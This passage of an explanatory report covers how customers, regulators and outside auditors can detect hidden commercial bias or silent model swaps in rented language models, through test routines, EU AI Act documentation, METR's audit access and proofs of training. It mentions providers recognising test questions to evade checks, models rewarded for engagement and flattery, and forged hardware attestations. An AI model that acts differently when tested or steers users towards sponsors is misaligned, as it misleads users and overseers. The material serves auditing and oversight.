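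A provider might replace the model for only some requests. In the experiments in *Contagious Fingerprints*, the test always detected the replacement when another model answered every message in the later part of a conversation. When the other model answered only a quarter of those messages, the test detected it about 35% of the time after eight messages. Providers could also recognise test questions and treat them differently, one of several evasions that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers. The letter "x" would be easy to recognise as a test, but a travel agency can write test questions that look exactly like its ordinary traffic.

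None of these tests can show why a model changed. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a change in the model's weights from a change in the computers running it, and one of their 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the service displayed tokens. Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation when a fixed version starts to behave differently. A year without a detected change doesn't show that a model is neutral either, because a model that favoured airline A from the first day and never changed would pass every test.

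### A routine for the customer

A customer can combine a cheap test for any change with a slower test for the bias it cares about.

1. **Fix the version.** The agency uses a dated or otherwise fixed model name, and records that name with its settings, system prompt and the full text of every test answer.
2. **Store a set of purchasing questions.** It writes 100 realistic requests, each with two offers, one from airline A and one from an equally well-known rival. Swapping the names and reversing the order gives four versions of each request, or 400 in all. A model that judges only the offers will choose A in half of them, whichever offer is better.
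3. **Repeat the set.** The agency runs it several times in the first week to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed, then once a month and whenever the cheap test raises an alarm.
4. **Ask a second provider.** It sends the same questions to the same model on another host, and to a different company's model.

With 400 answers in each round, the agency has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in A's share from 50% to 60%. At 1,000 tokens per question and 300 per answer, a round would cost about $2.60 at the GPT-4.1 prices in the table. To have the same chance of detecting a two-point rise, the agency would need about 9,800 answers a round, which would cost about $65. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more, but the price would still be small for a company whose sales depend on the recommendations.

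The questions should include all the flight information, and web search should be turned off, so that new web pages can't change the answers. The second provider then helps narrow down the cause of any change.

| What the agency sees | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The cheap test raises an alarm, but A's share stays the same | An update that does not affect these recommendations |
| A's share rises on one host only | That host's filters, settings or added instructions |
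| A's share rises on both hosts, but not in the other company's model | A change by the developer |
| A's share rises in every model | The agency's own questions or software |
| A's share is high from the first day | The model's original training or settings, or a preference for A's name that it learned from the web |

Comparing hosts is informative because they are supposed to run the same weights. Anthropic stated in older documentation that model versions with the same date were identical on every platform. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used this approach to compare DeepSeek-R1 on two hosts.

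Before a model is retired, the old and new versions are both on sale for a few months. This gives the agency a rare chance to put the same questions to each on the same day with the same system prompt. It is the closest the agency can get to comparing two checkpoints, though the comparison is crude because everything about the training may have changed between the versions. Once the old model is withdrawn, the agency has only its stored answers.

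### Questions for the contract

Some facts can come only from the provider, so the agency should request them in writing before it signs.

- Did any reward, preference data or test used to choose the released version measure clicks, purchases, return visits or users' ratings?
- Did any advertiser or commercial partner supply training text, or did a model with a sponsor in its instructions write any of it?
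- Which companies pay the provider for promotion, and which of its own products might the model recommend?
- Does the provider or host add instructions to requests, or send some of them to another model?
- How much notice will customers get of changes to the weights, filters or routing, and how long will the old version remain available?
- May an independent auditor inspect the reward records and an earlier checkpoint under a confidentiality agreement?

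The first question covers the choice between finished models as well as training. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that a company can select a version partly because users return to it more often. The wording also matters, because a company that rewards its model for keeping customers in the app could still truthfully say, "We do not train on advertising data."

A provider's answer is more useful in a contract than on a marketing page, because the customer may be able to claim damages if it turns out to be false. But it doesn't prove anything about the model, and the customer would still need evidence before it could sue. Large buyers may get detailed answers, while a small travel agency will probably have to accept the standard terms and whatever the law requires the provider to disclose. A refusal to answer isn't evidence of a commercial reward, since providers have other reasons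 for secrecy.

### Renting or running an open model

A company can avoid some of these problems by using a model whose weights are public. If the company runs the model on its own computers, nobody can change the model without the company's knowledge. The company can also read every logit and activation, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same weights. If the developer has also released the base model, the company can compare the two to measure whether fine-tuning moved the model towards particular brands.

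A company that rents an open model from a host gives up much of this advantage. The 11 services that failed Gao and colleagues' test all claimed to offer Llama, and some were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open models, but most of the services they monitored hosted open models, so this doesn't show that closed models are more stable. A customer who rents an open model can still download the released weights and test the service against them.

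Developers who publish a model's weights rarely publish the training data or the rewards. Anyone can examine the weights of Kimi K3, but they contain no record of whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. In a dispute over whether Moonshot had rewarded the model for favouring a shop, the weights would also contain no record to check.

Olmo 3 is a rare exception, because a customer could trace a preference for airline A to a training step and search the examples used there. Even with that access, Parikh could not fully explain why Olmo came to favour different brands. Olmo is also less capable than the closed models a business could rent.

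## Disclosure rules and access for outside auditors

A travel agency in the European Union has some right to information about the model it pays to use, whatever its contract says. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Under the version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a provider must write documentation for regulators, documentation for businesses that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content. None of these duties mentions commercial aims by name, so whether a provider has to reveal one depends on the wording of the required fields.

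### What providers must write down in the EU

The agency would receive the documentation meant for businesses. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, number of parameters and maximum input size. The only item about how the model was trained covers the type, origin and curation of the data, and no item covers the reward used in training.

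A provider that trained on thumbs-up ratings might therefore have to list user feedback as a type of data, but it would not have to say how heavily it weighted the feedback or why it used it. If the provider had instead added a small bonus to the reward whenever the model recommended a partner's hotel, it would not have to list the bonus, because a line of code is not data. The provider must also give businesses a good understanding of the model's limitations, and the agency could argue that favouring one airline is a limitation. But this duty does not override trade secret protection, and the provider would probably claim that its reward is a trade secret.

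The documentation for regulators must be more detailed. Annex XI requires the provider to describe its training methods, the reasons for its main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A reward for return visits or for recommending partners should appear there. But the provider hands over this documentation only when a national authority or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) requests it. The authorities must keep it confidential, so the agency can't read it.

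A vague answer might also be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The sample answer on training in the Code's documentation form describes a model post-trained on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. OpenAI could have described its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in much the same words.

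Providers write the public summary using an AI Office template that covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. They must state whether they trained on data from their users, AI-generated text or licensed content, but they do not have to name the companies that licensed the content.

| Document | Who can read it | A reward for return visits | Training text from a commercial partner |
|---|---|---|---|
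| Annex XI documentation | Regulators, on request | Should appear, perhaps in vague terms | Should appear as a source of data |
| Annex XII documentation | Businesses that build on the model | No field | Type and origin, subject to trade secrets |
| Public summary | Anyone | No field, though it shows whether user data was used | Shows that content was licensed, but not by whom |

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to a law firm's guide, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

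The Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, did not change these powers. It also made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems built by the developer of the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. This helps in a case like ChatGPT, because one regulator can ask about both the app that shows the ads and the model's training.

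Article 92 of the EU AI Act is probably the best legal route to an outside audit in Europe. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. It is unclear how often the Commission will use this power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. Models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

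Even strict enforcement would not stop a company from training its model to sell, because Article 53 requires a provider to document a commercial reward but does not forbid using one. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Its preamble states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

### Hidden advertising

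Rules on hidden advertising cover commercial motives, but they govern what consumers see. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which it considers to include advertisements disguised as independent content. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff applied this principle to chatbots and wrote that people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion presented as editorial content and search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking.

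These rules work well for the flight-booking experiments, because the sponsor's name was in the system prompt and the website could have labelled the answer. They are poorly suited to a bias trained into the model's weights. If training on a partner's behalf had raised airline A's share of recommendations from 50% to 60%, most of the answers recommending A would have done so without that training. Even the company couldn't tell which recommendations the training had changed, so a label on all of them would usually be wrong. If the company had instead rewarded the model for return visits, there would be no advertiser to name.

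A general notice that training had favoured airline A would be more accurate. A regulator might well demand one, but it would first have to find out about the training.

Investigators can sometimes force a company to produce that evidence. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain, among other things, how their companion chatbots make money from engagement. The records that state attorneys general have demanded from OpenAI could also reveal evidence that no labelling rule would. But investigations like these usually begin with visible harm. GPT-4o's flattery and the injuries alleged in the lawsuits attracted attention that a two-point lean towards one airline would not.

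### What companies disclose by choice

American law requires much less documentation than the AI Act. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how they serve the system's purpose. These details could reveal the use of a partner's text more readily than the EU's public summary. Both summaries describe the training data but not the rewards used in training.

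Beyond that, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models after release.

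aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a summary of the results, calls the drop a "backslide". That is only partly fair. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had changed the indicators and raised the bar for several of them, so a company that published exactly as much as before could have lost points. The group of companies had changed as well.

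The Index is a weak guide to commercial training. The first edition, from 2023, gave one point for describing the learning objective at each stage of training. A company could earn it by writing that it had trained its model on human preferences, which is true of nearly every assistant and does not rule out a reward that raises revenue. The 2025 scores also apply to old models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 among those scored. Seven of the companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers wrote the other six from what they could find.

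More information now goes to regulators and chosen partners than to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments favour disclosure "behind closed doors", which cannot earn public trust by itself. For commercial bias, though, private disclosure to an independent party may be the most outsiders can realistically get, because the evidence is what companies guard most closely.

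### Letting an evaluator in

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, on the grounds that an auditor who can only send prompts may miss failures that did not come up in the test and can't reliably trace a failure to its cause. With the weights, an auditor can search for problem inputs more efficiently, read activations and try further fine-tuning. With the data, code and internal documents, the auditor can also look for the decisions behind a behaviour. Anthropic's auditing game later gave this argument some support, as only the teams with deeper access succeeded.

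The most extensive recent example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

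*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. An auditor looking for a commercial reward would need to see much the same parts of the company, though METR was not looking at advertising.

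METR's access let it compare Anthropic's private and published accounts. Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

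The same kind of comparison would help test OpenAI's promise of independent answers. If an internal memo showed that a new reward had raised clicks on ads by 3%, an evaluator who read it would learn more than a customer could from thousands of test questions.

Readers of METR's findings could not check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According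 to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This arrangement might work better for a commercial audit. METR was estimating a quantity from ambiguous evidence, so readers needed the details to judge the estimate. A commercial auditor could answer yes-or-no questions such as "Did any reward measure clicks or purchases?", and the answers would be of little use to a rival. Before the audit, the developer and the auditor could agree on a short list of such questions whose answers the developer may not redact. The exact weight of each reward could stay secret.

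### Objections to deeper access

Developers' main fear about outside audits is leaks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

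The fear is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The combined secrets of several leading developers would make an evaluator a more attractive target than any one secret would.

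Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards:

- An interface can let auditors run calculations on the weights without downloading them.
- Auditors can work in a secure room, on machines that belong to the developer and have no way to copy files out.
- A contract can make them liable for leaks, and bar them from working for a competitor for some time afterwards.

Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few people inside the organisation may see.

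These measures address leaks much better than they address the company's control over the audit. Anthropic invited METR in and could refuse individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. A company that had trained its model to favour advertisers could decline to invite anyone, or define the audit so narrowly that auditors never examined the training reward. Even an evaluator with employee-like access might not hear about a training run that few employees know of. Legal powers such as the Commission's matter most for companies that would never volunteer for an audit.

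### Proving how a model was trained

If a developer could prove how it had trained a model, outsiders would not have to rely on an evaluator's word. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) described one way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. Changing one character in the file changes its hash completely, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. In outline, the procedure has four steps.

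1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The commitment stops it from trying many seeds and keeping one that suits it.
2. During training, the developer keeps the data, the code and regular checkpoints, and gives the auditor their hashes.
3. The auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. The developer reveals the files for those intervals, and the auditor confirms that they match the hashes.
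4. The auditor repeats the training for each chosen interval and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because processors working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. The auditor therefore has to allow a small margin.

Another check takes less compute and relies on models briefly overfitting to their most recent training data. A checkpoint should predict text from its latest training interval a little better than similar text it wasn't trained on. If a developer claims to have trained on neutral flight comparisons but actually used a partner's brochures, the checkpoint will not show this advantage on the comparisons.

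Random checks can easily miss a short piece of commercial training. If a developer divides training into 1,000 intervals and falsifies the records for 10 of them, an auditor who repeats 50 random intervals has about a 40% chance of including a false one, and would need to repeat about 260 for a 95% chance. Repeating all of the fine-tuning would make more sense, because it is much shorter than pretraining and is where a commercial reward is most likely to be. Even then, a few hundred advertisements added to a large interval might go undetected because they change the weights by less than the permitted margin.

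The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The auditor also sees the data and weights for the chosen intervals, so the procedure still needs a secure room or some other protection.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof can remove that need. It is a mathematical certificate that someone carried out a stated calculation correctly on files with given hashes, and it reveals nothing else about the files. In principle, a developer could publish one for an entire training run, and anyone could check it.

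Proving every training step this way would be very slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving one step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, and language models can have thousands of times as many parameters.

Newer systems prove less of the training process. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to the training data its developer claims to have used, without proving each training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) focuses on the fine-tuning stage and links the proof to the origin of the data and to a stated policy on its use. That focus is sensible when testing for commercial aims, as long as there is no reason to suspect the starting model.

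The most recent system, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), doesn't check training history at all, although its title includes "proof of training". The developer first commits to a finished checkpoint. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The developer can't adjust the model to suit the texts, because it committed to the weights before seeing them. The work needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took.

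| Method | What the auditor learns | Model size in the tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random intervals (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) | Whether the recorded data and code produce the recorded checkpoints | 124 million parameters | The same share of the training cost as the share of training repeated |
| Proving every step (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | That the developer carried out the stated training | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step |
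| Proving a result on chosen texts (Liang and colleagues) | How well a fixed checkpoint predicts the auditor's texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, not counting some operations |

Checking a proof from the last of these systems takes less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. The 131-second benchmark covers only the main operations inside the model, so producing a complete proof would take longer.

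A proof about a finished checkpoint may still be more useful for detecting commercial bias than one about training. An auditor could write 20 pairs of texts that are identical except that one recommends a partner's airline and the other an equally well-known rival. If the developer proved the result for each text separately, the auditor would learn which name the model assigns a higher probability, and by how much. With a second commitment, to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, the auditor could calculate how far fine-tuning had moved the model towards the partners without seeing the weights. Testing both checkpoints would take 80 proofs, or about three hours at 131 seconds each. Anyone whose requests the developer agreed to answer could then do model diffing, which is normally impossible with closed models.

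### Secure hardware

Special hardware can certify much larger calculations. Some processors have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, in which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter what is running. The chip signs a statement with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. For training, the statement would certify that a program with one hash ran on data with a second hash and produced weights with a third. The developer could then publish the statement without releasing the program, data or weights.

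This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip only has to do the ordinary calculation and sign the result. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the protected mode of Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, and found that it usually slowed a language model's answers by less than 7%. Training across thousands of processors would probably slow down more, since the processors constantly exchange data and would have to encrypt it.

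The weakness is that the developer has a reason to cheat and owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has. The developer could then use an extracted key to sign a statement describing training that never took place. An auditor would need to inspect the machines or have a third party run them.

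A proof of a model's training history applies only to weights with a particular hash. A customer who rents the model receives only text and cannot calculate the hash of the model that wrote it, so the provider could prove that one model had a clean history and serve another. To rule this out, the provider would have to run the rented model on secure hardware as well, or prove separately that each answer came from the weights with that hash.

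### A true record and an unknown purpose

Even if all of this works and a developer proves exactly which data, code and rewards produced the model it serves, auditors may still be unable to tell whether the reward favours airline A. The proof might show that the total reward was 80% quality and 20% approval as predicted by a second model trained on users' ratings. No product appears in that record. Whether the reward favours the airline depends on what the second model learned, and its weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other model.

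An auditor with access to the reward could test it directly by scoring the same answer twice with only the airline's name changed. If the version recommending A consistently scores higher, training on that reward would push the model towards A. This would be much stronger evidence than the finished model's answers, because it identifies what caused the lean. It still would not show that anyone intended the lean, since users may have rated answers about A more highly because they had enjoyed flying with it.

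The record may also leave out steps before and after training. If another model wrote the training examples from instructions that named a sponsor, a proof that begins with the finished examples would miss this. It would also miss the choice between finished versions of the model, which played a part in the GPT-4o case.

Two companies with different aims could have the same data, code and weights, and any proof based on these would also be the same. For example, both might reward user approval, one because its managers think satisfied users are getting good advice, and the other because satisfied users come back and see more ads. An investigator could tell the companies apart only from what people wrote and said when they chose the reward, such as memos, revenue targets and messages between colleagues. An evaluator inside the company can ask to see these documents and interview staff, and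 a court or regulator can demand the documents.
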